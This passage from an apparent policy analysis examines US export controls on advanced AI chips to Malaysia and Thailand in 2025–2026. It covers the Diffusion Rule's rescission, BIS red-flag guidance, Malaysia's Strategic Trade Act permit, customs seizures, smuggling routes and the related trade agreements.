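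The Semiconductor Industry Association also objected, and Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before it came out, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's later criticism was more specific than Nvidia's. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in late February, Microsoft asked the new administration to keep the security standards for data centres but remove the tiers and caps. It argued that customers in Tier 2 could no longer be sure of getting the computing power they would need later, and would turn to Chinese suppliers. Its president, Brad Smith, had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion, and wrote that Poland's leaders were asking why their country was in Tier 2.

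Microsoft had an interest in selling more computing power abroad, but its point about confidence is sound. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, and BIS had set no allocations beyond 2027. The warning about China was weaker in the short run. Chinese companies were paying smugglers for Nvidia chips, which suggests that Chinese chipmakers could not yet meet demand at home, let alone supply Malaysia or Poland. Microsoft itself expected China to gain "over time", as it had in 5G telecommunications.

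Malaysia's government sounded calmer. Bernama's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres* (2025) reports that on 16 January the deputy trade minister, Liew Chin Tong, said the restrictions would not affect existing data centres and the government would wait and see. In February he told parliament that Malaysia might face challenges in developing AI data centres but that these would not disrupt the industry. The day before, another minister had put investment in Malaysian data centres at 114.7 billion ringgit, according to The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025).

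RHB, a Malaysian investment bank, was more worried, and called the rule a structural risk to the industry's growth, TechNode Global reported. It thought the rule favoured large American cloud companies and would hurt co-location providers, which rent out data centre space to other companies. The numbers for Johor partly support this. American companies could largely have kept building, while a local provider would have depended on having validated tenants or becoming validated itself.

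### May 2025: no enforcement, and new red flags

On 13 May, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the department was abandoning the scheme. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The last reason closely matches Microsoft's complaint. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date.

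Despite the word "rescission" in its title, the announcement did not repeal the rule. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told his enforcement staff not to enforce it, and BIS said it planned to publish a regulation repealing it. Most of the scheme remained in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an online copy of the regulations, still included the scheme's guidelines for validated data centres. In practice, controls went back to where they had been in December 2024, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier explained in *Trade Compliance Flash*, and an ordinary Malaysian buyer still needed no licence.

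The same day, BIS issued *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists 11 red flags for sellers. Several concern the buyer's identity. A customer might have little or no presence online, or a website whose English version differs from the version in another language. It might use a virtual office as its address, share an address with a company on a US restricted list, or refuse to say where its parent company is. Others concern the goods, such as an unknown installation address or a freight forwarder named as the final recipient of a large number of servers.

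Two of the flags are a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also advised sellers to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, ask for a signed statement of end use, and visit the data centre or hire an independent auditor. It recommended extra scrutiny of data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of AI servers.

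This advice fits the known smuggling methods fairly well. The Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 H100s was new, and checking its date of incorporation or its owners might have exposed it. But it could have passed several of the other tests because it had a website and rented space in a real data centre, and anyone who visited soon after delivery would have found the chips in place.

Some of the guidance's red flags would also apply to honest buyers. The first is a customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, which describes most of the new data centre companies in Johor. A seller that refused all such customers would have little business left in Malaysia. The guidance created no new licence requirement, but a seller that ignored the red flags would be taking a legal risk, because it would find it harder to claim later that it had no "knowledge" of a diversion.

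The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls* (2025), issued with the guidance, dealt with chips that stay in place while Chinese companies use them. A seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, and that the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *AI diffusion rule rescinded* that BIS specifically mentioned cloud providers outside the United States, unlike in earlier rules and guidance. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they broke no rule.

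The legal requirement did not apply to training a model for an ordinary commercial customer in China. Yet the guidance suggested that cloud providers sign a statement that they were not giving Chinese companies access to chips for AI training, so sellers were asking customers to rule out work that was often still lawful.

### The draft reported on 4 July

Seven weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the rule could still change. BIS never published the draft, so everything known about it comes from these people.

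Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* reprinted the full report. According to its sources, the draft rule would have required licences to ship AI chips to the two countries, to keep the chips from reaching China through intermediaries there. Officials planned to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule at the same time, but to keep the controls on China and on more than 40 other countries covered by the 2023 rule.

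The draft would also have let companies headquartered in the United States and "a few dozen friendly nations" keep shipping AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for a few months after publication. Other exemptions would have prevented supply chain disruption. Bloomberg explained that many chip companies depend on Southeast Asian plants for packaging.

The report does not say which chips the draft covered, how BIS would have judged applications, or whether small orders would have been exempt. Bloomberg called the two countries "additions", which suggests that BIS meant to add them to the countries covered since 2023. If so, BIS would probably have presumed approval for ordinary buyers, as it did for many of those countries, and the licence requirement would have led to paperwork and delay more often than refusal.

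It is also unclear whether the temporary relief depended on where the seller or the buyer was headquartered. Bloomberg's wording refers to companies that ship chips. Read literally, it would have let Nvidia, as an American company, keep supplying any lawful Malaysian customer for the first few months. That would have given factories and cloud companies time to apply for licences, but smugglers could have used the same months to stockpile chips. If the relief depended on the buyer's headquarters, it would have covered American cloud companies but not their Malaysian competitors.

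Bloomberg gave background to the concern about Malaysia, including the surge in chip imports and the fraud case in Singapore over servers sent on to Malaysia. It cited no comparable evidence about Thailand. The Thai government had earlier told Bloomberg that it was waiting for details, and Malaysia's trade ministry had said the technology sector needed clear and consistent policies. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment.

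### A worldwide quota or a list of countries

The main argument for the Diffusion Rule's approach is that it left smugglers with no uncontrolled country to move to. Shell companies are cheap to set up, so if exports to Malaysia and Thailand need licences and exports to Indonesia do not, a broker can register a new company in Jakarta. The goods can even pass through a Malaysian port on the way, since transshipment does not make Malaysia the destination.

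Under the July draft, smuggling could have shifted in the same way to countries the rule did not cover. C4ADS traced smuggled chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. AI chip exports to Vietnam already required licences, and the draft would have added Malaysia but not India. The reported draft also left out Singapore, where companies paid for a large share of Nvidia's chips.

Moving to another country is harder for large operations. A front company that orders tens of thousands of chips needs a data centre that could plausibly run them, and few countries in the region have that much spare power. A licence requirement for Malaysia would therefore have been a significant obstacle to large-scale diversion, but would have done little to stop someone who buys one server at a time. The shipments through Vietnam suggest that small smugglers may not bother to move.

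Quotas also help when a large buyer has a convincing explanation for its purchases. Megaspeed, which denies smuggling, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, well over the Diffusion Rule's standard allocation for any one country. To build on that scale in a single country, the company would probably have needed validated status, and US officials would have examined its owners and customers first. Under the July draft, Megaspeed would have needed a licence to send chips to Malaysia or Thailand, but not to Indonesia.

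The caps would have limited smuggling less than their size suggests. Tier 2 contained well over 100 countries, each with an allocation of 50,000 H100s, or more than five million in all. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which would fit within the allocations of 14 countries. BIS designed the caps mainly to keep the largest AI training clusters in trusted hands. Most of the protection against diversion would have come from the licences, certifications and reports, which BIS could have required without capping purchases. Microsoft proposed a similar approach, dropping the caps but keeping the security standards.

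A worldwide scheme, however, takes a lot of staff time. BIS would have had to handle applications from most of the world and inspect the security arrangements of every operator that sought validated status. Microsoft supported that part of the rule but said the Commerce Department needed more resources for it. Officials reviewing a hospital in Switzerland or a bank in Poland would have had less time for a new company in Johor.

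A short list of countries lets officials concentrate on the places where they have evidence of diversion, and it avoids insulting dozens of partners by putting them in a lower tier. But honest buyers in the listed countries may lose business to neighbours for reasons they cannot control. A list also needs constant revision, and each addition means a new dispute with another government. If the only aim was to prevent diversion, the better design was probably to require reporting of large sales everywhere, and licences only where the reports or other evidence gave cause for concern. Neither the Diffusion Rule's limits nor the July draft ever applied to actual trade, so there are no results to compare.

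### Why the draft did not become a rule in 2025

BIS did not issue the draft in 2025, and there seems to be no official explanation or detailed press account of the decision. The circumstances suggest a few reasons, but these are only inferences.

Officials may not have agreed on what should replace the Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg's sources said the draft was far from a complete replacement. It left open what security conditions should apply to American chips in foreign data centres, which mattered greatly to the Gulf states because they wanted to buy large numbers of chips. It was also unclear whether more countries would need licences. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centre and the cloud service. The July draft, as reported, did nothing to implement that idea.

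Later in July, Malaysia began to require its own permit for exports and transshipment of American AI chips. TechNode Global reported that the Malaysian investment bank MIDF hoped this would "placate the US". MIDF also mentioned speculation that Washington would replace the tiers with agreements between governments and relax the 7 per cent limit on American cloud companies. If US officials were considering such agreements, they had a reason to hold the draft back and use it in negotiations. Malaysia and Thailand were also bargaining with Washington over tariffs that summer, and a new restriction would have complicated those talks.

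## What chip tracking asks of Malaysian and Thai customs, from July 2025

On 14 July 2025, ten days after Bloomberg reported the US draft, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) published *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The announcement required a permit, with immediate effect, to export such chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. It also cited a duty to notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment.

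Malaysian officials now had grounds under their own law to stop a shipment of chips bound for China. But the permit covers only chips that leave the country or pass through it. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry confirmed in November 2026 that importing AI chips needed no permit or licence. A company in Johor could therefore import a thousand servers without telling the office that would later have to control their export.

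### The Strategic Trade Act and its catch-all clause

The permit requirement comes from the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Malaysia passed to control trade in arms and in goods useful for weapons of mass destruction. The trade minister publishes a list of "strategic items", and anyone exporting a listed item needs a permit, whatever the buyer's intended use. Section 12 is a catch-all clause for unlisted goods. It requires notice only when the exporter knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the goods in a "restricted activity".

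MITI put AI chips under section 12 and described this as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list. A year later it still had not added them. *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, a July 2026 entry in the World Trade Organization's database of trade restrictions, describes the chips as "unlisted strategic goods".

This condition matters because the Act defines a restricted activity as supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or taking part in transactions with people who do. A Chinese company training a chatbot does not obviously meet that definition. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), the legal instrument behind the announcement, repeats the condition. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that,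 on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a restricted activity need not give notice. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also questioned how far the ministry would examine sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

The ministry reads the duty more broadly. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells anyone whose product meets the technical specification, or who cannot tell whether it does, to submit an assessment form, regardless of suspicion. The ministry also said in its November 2026 statement that companies must first obtain a permit. An exporter would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading, but a defendant could argue for it in court, and the directive's wording would support the argument.

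Listing the chips would remove the doubt. Diplomacy may be one reason for the delay. MITI says it does not enforce export controls imposed unilaterally by other countries, a position that would be harder to maintain if a US performance threshold appeared on Malaysia's own list. The catch-all clause lets the government cite a multilateral duty instead. Malaysia's WTO notification refers to United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups.

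The legal doubt may not affect every server. The directive includes codes such as 4A003.u, for computers that already appear on the strategic items list and also contain a chip above the AI threshold. Baker McKenzie notes that listed goods need a permit regardless of the directive. A server whose features put it on the list could therefore need a permit even if nobody suspects a link to weapons.

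The announcement and the directive also differ on whether a chip's origin matters. The announcement covers chips "of US origin", but customs officers usually determine origin by where a product was made, and the H100 is made in Taiwan. Read that way, the control would not cover most of Nvidia's chips. The directive defines the chips by performance and does not mention origin, so it avoids this problem.

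The directive's thresholds largely copy the US ones. Code 3U090 corresponds to the American 3A090 and covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some slower chips with a high "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres). Without the density measure, a manufacturer could stay under the limit by selling several small chips in place of a large one. The directive has no equivalent of 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory in the US rules, so it doesn't apply to a shipment of memory alone.

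### Notices, permits and penalties

The official in charge is the Strategic Trade Controller, who heads a secretariat within MITI. An exporter emails the secretariat a form at least 30 days before the shipment, and the secretariat tells the exporter whether a permit is needed. If it is, the exporter applies for one.

The form requires the chip's model, manufacturer and quantity, the end user's name and address, the intended use, and the route, carrier and final destination. The applicant must also state whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned it. The form has no question about the end user's parent company, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Jakarta could appear simply as an Indonesian buyer, although the US headquarters test would treat it as Chinese.

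Applicants must also attach a re-export licence from the country of origin. The form requires a US licence only "if applicable", since many lawful re-exports have needed none. A missing licence would be obvious for a server going to Shenzhen. Malaysia thus asks for the document that US law requires without enforcing that law directly.

In its *Announcements* (2025), MITI promised to process strategic trade applications within five working days. It set no deadline for answering the initial notice, so an exporter cannot be sure of having a permit by the end of the 30 days. Thirty days is also long for air freight, since a forwarder may learn of a shipment only a few days before it flies, and transferring it between aircraft takes only hours.

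Companies with an approved internal compliance programme can apply for permits that cover several shipments, though MITI decides each application case by case. This matters most to the server factories in Johor, where a separate form for every consignment would mean a lot of paperwork for both the companies and the secretariat.

A person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.4 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit. Those who break it unknowingly are still liable, but the maximum penalties are halved. For listed goods, the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) proposed harsher terms, with minimum fines of 10 million ringgit for an individual who knowingly broke the law and 20 million for a company.

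The bill also gave the minister the power to publish a list of restricted end users, who can receive strategic or unlisted items only under a special permit, and prohibited end users, who cannot receive them at all. Listing a suspected front company could avoid the argument about weapons, because prosecutors would not have to prove what the exporter suspected about the company's plans. They would still need to show that the company was the real recipient, and a smuggler could register another company.

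MITI's published notices contain no figures for forms received, permits issued or applications refused. An industry representative quoted by Bernama in the week of the announcement said that companies needed to know what to report and what counted as notification. The ministry's guideline covers part of this, but critics at law firms would still find the link to weapons unresolved.

### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

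The clearest results so far are two seizures in 2026, both in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that on 5 June officers found 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, described in the shipping papers as "computer components" in transit through Malaysia to another Asian country. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that on 15 October officers stopped another 30, worth about 50 million ringgit and described as electric components. Customs linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts.

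The October servers were worth about 1.7 million ringgit each, more than twice as much as those seized in June, so they probably held newer chips or more of them. Customs did not name the model or the destination in either case.

If every server held eight chips, the two seizures covered 816 chips, or about 0.3 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025. Malaysia may be the route for only part of that total, and officers may have stopped other shipments without announcing them, but they probably still stopped only a small share.

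The seizures probably hurt those involved more than a fine would. A company's maximum fine under section 12 is less than half the value of the October shipment, and the smuggler also loses the servers. Prosecutors also have an easier charge in the Customs Act 1967, which makes it an offence to give customs false information. They can prove it by comparing the papers with the contents of the crate, without connecting a chip to a weapon.

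### Thailand and Singapore

Thailand's equivalent law is the Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Related Items Act of 2019, which took effect in January 2020. The Ministry of Commerce's Department of Foreign Trade runs the system, and the customs department checks goods at the border. Like Malaysia's Act, the Thai law provides for licences for listed goods with both civilian and military uses and has a catch-all for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It covers exports from Thailand, re-exports, transshipment and transit.

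The Act left many details, including the control list and licensing procedures, to later regulations. Licensing for listed goods may not be fully in operation. Even a complete system might not cover AI chips as such, because control lists in the region draw mainly on multilateral agreements, while the TPP threshold is an American measure. An H100 server might still need a Thai licence because of its overall computing speed, its encryption or a suspected weapons use. Thailand appears to have no directive on AI chips comparable to Malaysia's.

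A Thai officer who finds an undeclared AI server in transit may therefore have fewer grounds to act than a Malaysian one. The Thai officer can still act on a false declaration, but has much weaker grounds for holding the server if the papers describe it accurately and name a plausible buyer in Hong Kong, even when the shipment breaks US law.

Singapore has the oldest system of the three. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act has been in force since 2003, and Singapore Customs both issues the permits and checks the cargo. In Malaysia and Thailand, a trade ministry has to pass its information to a separate customs service. Singapore also has a catch-all control on items linked to weapons of mass destruction. Its permit requirements are narrower for transit than for exports, which suits a port that depends on transit trade.

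Singapore's law has much the same limit as Malaysia's, since neither government enforces another country's unilateral controls. Singapore's prosecutors charged fraud in the case of the servers sent on to Malaysia, which let them pursue an alleged lie to the supplier about the servers' destination without first showing that the servers were strategic goods.

### Tariff codes, manifests and free zones

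Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit tariff codes that countries can extend with more digits. Servers usually come under 8471.50, for the processing units of computers. Separate GPU cards often come under 8473.30, for computer parts, and bare processors under 8542.31. None of these codes depends on total processing performance (TPP), so an ordinary file server and a machine with eight H100s can both come under 8471.50.

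AI chips are harder for Malaysian customs to flag by computer than ball bearings. In December 2024 MITI issued a section 12 directive on ball bearings that named four tariff codes, so a computer could flag every declaration that used one of them. The AI chip directive lists technical codes and performance thresholds but no tariff codes, and the tariff line in its WTO notification is "00". Flagging every declaration under tariff code 8471.50 would stop a large part of the country's electronics trade.

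Governments could add digits for servers with controlled chips. Honest importers would then produce much better statistics. Smugglers would go on writing "computer components".

Customs gets even less information about cargo that is only passing through. The carrier files a manifest, which lists what is on the ship or aircraft with a short description, a weight and the names of a sender and a recipient. When a forwarder combines several customers' goods, both names may be those of forwarders. The 2010 bill defines transshipment as moving goods between conveyances under a through bill of lading, a through air waybill or a manifest, so Malaysian law clearly covers this cargo. But the officer still has to identify the right crate from a manifest entry that may be deliberately misleading.

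Both seizures took place in a free zone, which customs law treats as outside the country for most duties. Companies can store, repack and re-export goods there without the usual import procedures. Because no duty is at stake, officers have little financial reason to open a box. MITI's guideline applies the chip control in free zones and lists it as a red flag when goods are sent there and their onward destination is unclear.

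There is too much trade for random searches to work. In 2024, Port Klang handled about 14.6 million twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU) and Tanjung Pelepas, in Johor, about 12 million. Together that is more than 70,000 a day, though ports count a transshipped container twice, once when it is unloaded and once when it is reloaded. Thailand's main port, Laem Chabang, handled more than nine million and Singapore about 41 million. Malaysia's statistics department, DOSM (2025), valued the country's re-exports in October 2025 at 39.1 billion ringgit, or 26.4 per cent of its exports. The servers seized a year later were worth about an eighth of one per cent of that month's total.

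Smugglers may prefer aircraft because servers are valuable and buyers are in a hurry. That would narrow the search to a few airports, where officers can look for cargo that is too heavy or too valuable for its description. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and can draw about 10 kilowatts, many times as much as an ordinary server. An officer who opens the crate can check the power rating on the label without knowing about chip design.

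Identifying the chip takes more skill. Officers can't measure TPP at a cargo terminal, so they need a model number and a data sheet, or somebody to call. Heat sinks cover the processors, and a smuggler can change the labels. A list of controlled models with photographs would probably help more than the directive's formulas, though somebody would have to update it with each new product.

Much of the work falls on freight forwarders, whom the directive makes legally liable for compliance. In October 2025, MITI and a US State Department border security programme held a one-day workshop for them in Kuala Lumpur, with 40 places. An online session in August was open to everyone, but a small forwarder that missed both would have had to rely on the guideline alone.

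### Ten servers from Taiwan to Hong Kong

Suppose a Singapore distributor buys ten H100 servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer and sells them to an operator in Johor. The servers arrive by air in Kuala Lumpur, sit in the free zone, and then go to a data centre. Two months later the operator sells them to another Malaysian company, which ships them through Bangkok to Hong Kong as "computer components". The table shows what officials could learn at each stage under the rules in force before the US licence requirement of November 2026.

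| Stage | What officials can learn | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale through Singapore | The distributor's identity, if they examine its accounts | The servers, which never enter Singapore |
| Storage in the free zone | Malaysian customs has the carrier, weight and a short description | The chip model and perhaps the buyer |
| Import into Malaysia | Malaysian customs has the importer, value and tariff code | Whether the code refers to controlled servers; MITI receives no notice |
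| Installation in Johor | MITI may see the servers on a visit | Who owns each one and who uses it |
| Resale within Malaysia | The two companies have an invoice | The sale itself, since neither customs nor MITI has to approve it |
| Export from Malaysia | Malaysian customs has the new owner's name and a false description | The need for a permit, unless an officer opens a crate |
| Change of aircraft in Bangkok | Thai customs has a manifest for a few hours | The earlier sales and the real contents |

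Malaysian customs has two records of the same servers, but they list different companies and describe the servers differently. Nobody has an obvious reason to compare them. Serial numbers would connect the two records if importers had to declare them and customs kept them in a searchable form. US officials can also ask to see the servers in Johor through an end-use check, but inspectors would find everything in order during the first two months.

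Under the Act, exporters, traders and brokers must keep records of their transactions, according to a guide by MITI (2015). These records help investigators who already have a suspect but are less useful for finding one, because each company keeps its own records and a shell company may keep none.

After allegations about Megaspeed, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) and customs began checking whether chips imported by Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, had later left the country. Speedmatrix had brought its own servers into data centres where it was a tenant. MITI said its officials' visits to those sites were routine monitoring and did not clear the company. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports a wider review of chips that entered or passed through Malaysia.

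The permit does not apply when a Chinese customer rents servers that stay in Johor, because nothing is exported. The Straits Times reports that Malaysia investigated the 2025 reports of a Chinese company using Nvidia servers there and found no evidence of illicit trade in chips. That finding does not contradict the original story, which did not allege that any chips had left Malaysia.

### The costs and the likely return

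Malaysia's permit mostly burdens honest exporters. A server factory has to classify its products, file notices a month ahead and maintain a compliance programme, while a smuggler doesn't file and risks a search. If the delays are long enough, a manufacturer may put its next factory in a country without such a rule. Customs officers also have to spend time on goods that bring in no duty and mostly threaten another country's security.

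In return, the government hopes to keep its access to the chips. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the country's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021, and they are worth far less without processors. MITI's original announcement also warned companies about secondary sanctions, which are penalties that a foreign government imposes on businesses outside its territory. Investment can suffer even before a new rule takes effect. On 13 November 2026, amid the Megaspeed allegations, Teoh reported that bankers estimated about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

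The permit and the loss of smuggled trade cost Malaysia little compared with those sums. A crate passing through the airport earns a forwarder's fee and some handling charges, whereas a data centre brings construction work and years of spending on power. But better enforcement cannot give Malaysia certainty about US rules. Malaysia introduced the permit in July 2025 and seized two large shipments, yet the United States still imposed a licence requirement in November 2026. The seizures may even have strengthened the American case by confirming that smugglers used the route.

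Requiring importers to register chips would probably help more than stricter export checks, because it would give officials the customer records they lack. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) lists 117 approved data centre projects, few enough for officials to ask each for serial numbers and an annual inventory. Smaller buyers would be harder to cover. A front company could file false returns, but it would have to account for specific machines, and an inspector could check whether they were there.

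Thailand has a smaller data centre industry to protect, so it has had less reason to build a register of its data centres. Building one would also be easier now, while it has few sites. The harder problem for Thai customs is cargo that stops in Bangkok for a few hours, which the register would not cover. Officers would need advance warning from the country where the shipment began, and Malaysian customs currently may not know what a shipment contains either.

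## Trade agreements, tariffs and a withdrawn global permit rule, August 2025 to October 2026

From August 2025 to October 2026, BIS added no licence requirement for ordinary buyers in Malaysia or Thailand. Instead, the US government sought promises on export controls from both countries in tariff negotiations. BIS also relaxed its policy on some sales to China, and it considered and then dropped a worldwide permit rule.

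### The tariff on transshipped goods

In April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs, import duties with a separate rate for each country. Yusof (2026) reports in *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* that Malaysia's rate started at 24 per cent and fell to 19 per cent in August. Thailand's fell from 36 to 19 per cent. An executive order of 31 July 2025 added a 40 per cent tariff on goods transshipped to evade these duties.

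The order targeted tariff evasion rather than chip smuggling. For example, a trader might ship Chinese-made desk lamps to Port Klang, relabel them "Made in Malaysia" and send them on to Los Angeles to get the lower Malaysian rate. The lamps would still count as Chinese under US customs law, which generally treats goods as coming from the last country where someone turned them into a substantially different product.

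Tariff transshipment involves lying about where goods entering the United States were made, whereas chip diversion involves lying about the buyer or destination. A correctly labelled server assembled in Johor breaks no tariff rule if it goes to Shenzhen, but it still needs a US licence.

Tariff rules and chip export rules also differ in the evidence available to enforce them. US customs can hold a shipment of lamps in Los Angeles and ask the importer for factory records, but a server flown from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong never passes a US officer. A genuine certificate of origin does not show who will buy the server next.

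The 40 per cent tariff was of little use against chip smuggling because US import duties do not apply to servers going to China, and the United States had exempted computers and semiconductors from the reciprocal tariffs in April 2025. The tariffs mattered for chips mainly because they gave Washington something to bargain with.

### Malaysia's promise to align with US export controls

Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States would keep its 19 per cent reciprocal tariff on Malaysian goods but exempt 1,711 categories. The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* puts the exempted goods at about $5.2 billion, or 12 per cent of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024.

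In return, Malaysia accepted a long list of obligations in The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Under Article 5.3, Malaysia must combat transshipment that evades US duties. Under Article 5.2, it must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It must also stop Malaysian companies from weakening those controls or "backfilling", which means supplying customers that American companies have had to stop supplying.

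Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so agreeing to "align" with US controls was a large concession on paper. The agreement does not define "align", so the extent of the concession is unclear. On a narrow reading, Malaysia would only have to stop its companies from undermining US controls, and the July 2025 permit might already meet most of that requirement. A broad reading would require Malaysia to copy the controls into its own law. MITI would then need to add a question to its form about who owns a buyer's parent company, and refuse a sale to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Jakarta.

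The obligation also applies "through its domestic regulatory process", which gives Malaysia some control over how and when it complies. A separate paragraph requires Malaysia to cooperate in restricting Malaysians' dealings with companies on the US Entity List, within the limits of domestic law.

The United States promised little on chips in return. If it determines that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" take that into account in administering its export controls. The agreement does not rule out a licence requirement for Malaysia, and Article 7.4 preserves each side's right to impose further tariffs for security reasons.

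Two less prominent articles could affect chip tracking. Malaysia agreed to allow full processing of customs paperwork before goods arrive, which might give officers time to identify suspicious shipments. It also agreed not to use import licensing in a way that restricts American goods. MITI would have to consider this commitment if it began to register AI chip imports, although a register that only recorded serial numbers and buyers would probably be acceptable. The H100 is made in Taiwan, so it may not count as an American good.

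### Thailand's looser framework

Thailand agreed to much less. The White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States-Thailand Agreement* (2025) kept Thailand's tariff at 19 per cent and set out terms for a later agreement. The two countries would only "cooperate" on export controls, in a sentence that also covers investment security and duty evasion. Thailand did not promise to align with US controls, and the statement did not mention the Entity List. The statement was not legally binding (Arunmas, *Reciprocal trade discussions to be finalised by year-end*, Bangkok Post, 2025).

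Thailand also promised to abolish its customs reward system, under which officers and informers receive a share of the penalties for customs breaches. This might make it harder to catch smugglers, because the rewards give officers a financial reason to open a crate marked "computer components" even if no duty is owed on it. But the rewards also encourage officers to look for trivial errors, so honest importers have good reason to dislike them.

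The United States and Thailand hoped to finish the full agreement by the end of 2025 but did not. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, they announced only a "substantial conclusion in their negotiations" on 17 November 2026. The Thai political analyst Lohatepanont notes in *Thailand and America Step Closer to a Trade Agreement* (2026) that this was still not a final agreement, and that Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said at the signing that "there is a little more to do". The White House promises more "economic security alignment" in a fact sheet that Lohatepanont quotes. That could mean export controls, but the fact sheet does not elaborate.

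### After the Supreme Court ruling

The reciprocal tariffs relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump then ended the tariffs based on the Act, as the law firm White & Case describes in *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision*. The 40 per cent transshipment tariff also ended because it was part of the same scheme. Under older laws, US customs could still penalise importers for lying about where goods were made.

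The ruling did not affect the chip controls. BIS issues those under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which explicitly covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

The status of Malaysia's agreement was less clear. In March 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said, "It is not on hold. It's null and void", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*, by the economist Tham Siew Yean, reports that Johari appeared to retreat a day later, saying that Malaysia had not heard from the United States about a cancellation. Neither side had given formal written notice of termination, according to RANE's *Malaysia U.S. Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). Under the agreement, termination takes effect only 180 days after that notice.

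Tham writes that the clauses on export controls arguably survived the Supreme Court's ruling because they never depended on the emergency tariff law. That is probably right, but Malaysia's promise to align with US export controls appears never to have become binding, regardless of the ruling. The agreement enters into force 60 days after both governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. Tham notes that Malaysia had signed the agreement but not ratified it, and there is no sign that it has done so since.

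Both governments have nevertheless kept using the agreement. After the ruling, Trump imposed a temporary 10 per cent tariff on imports from most countries. It expired in July 2026, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) replaced it with duties under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. Its stated reason was that 60 economies had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. Thompson Hine's *USTR to Implement Tariffs in Section 301 Forced Labor Investigations* (2026) explains that one way to qualify for a 10 per cent rate was to have promised an import ban in a reciprocal trade agreement. Malaysia got 10 per cent, while Thailand and Singapore got 12.5 per cent.

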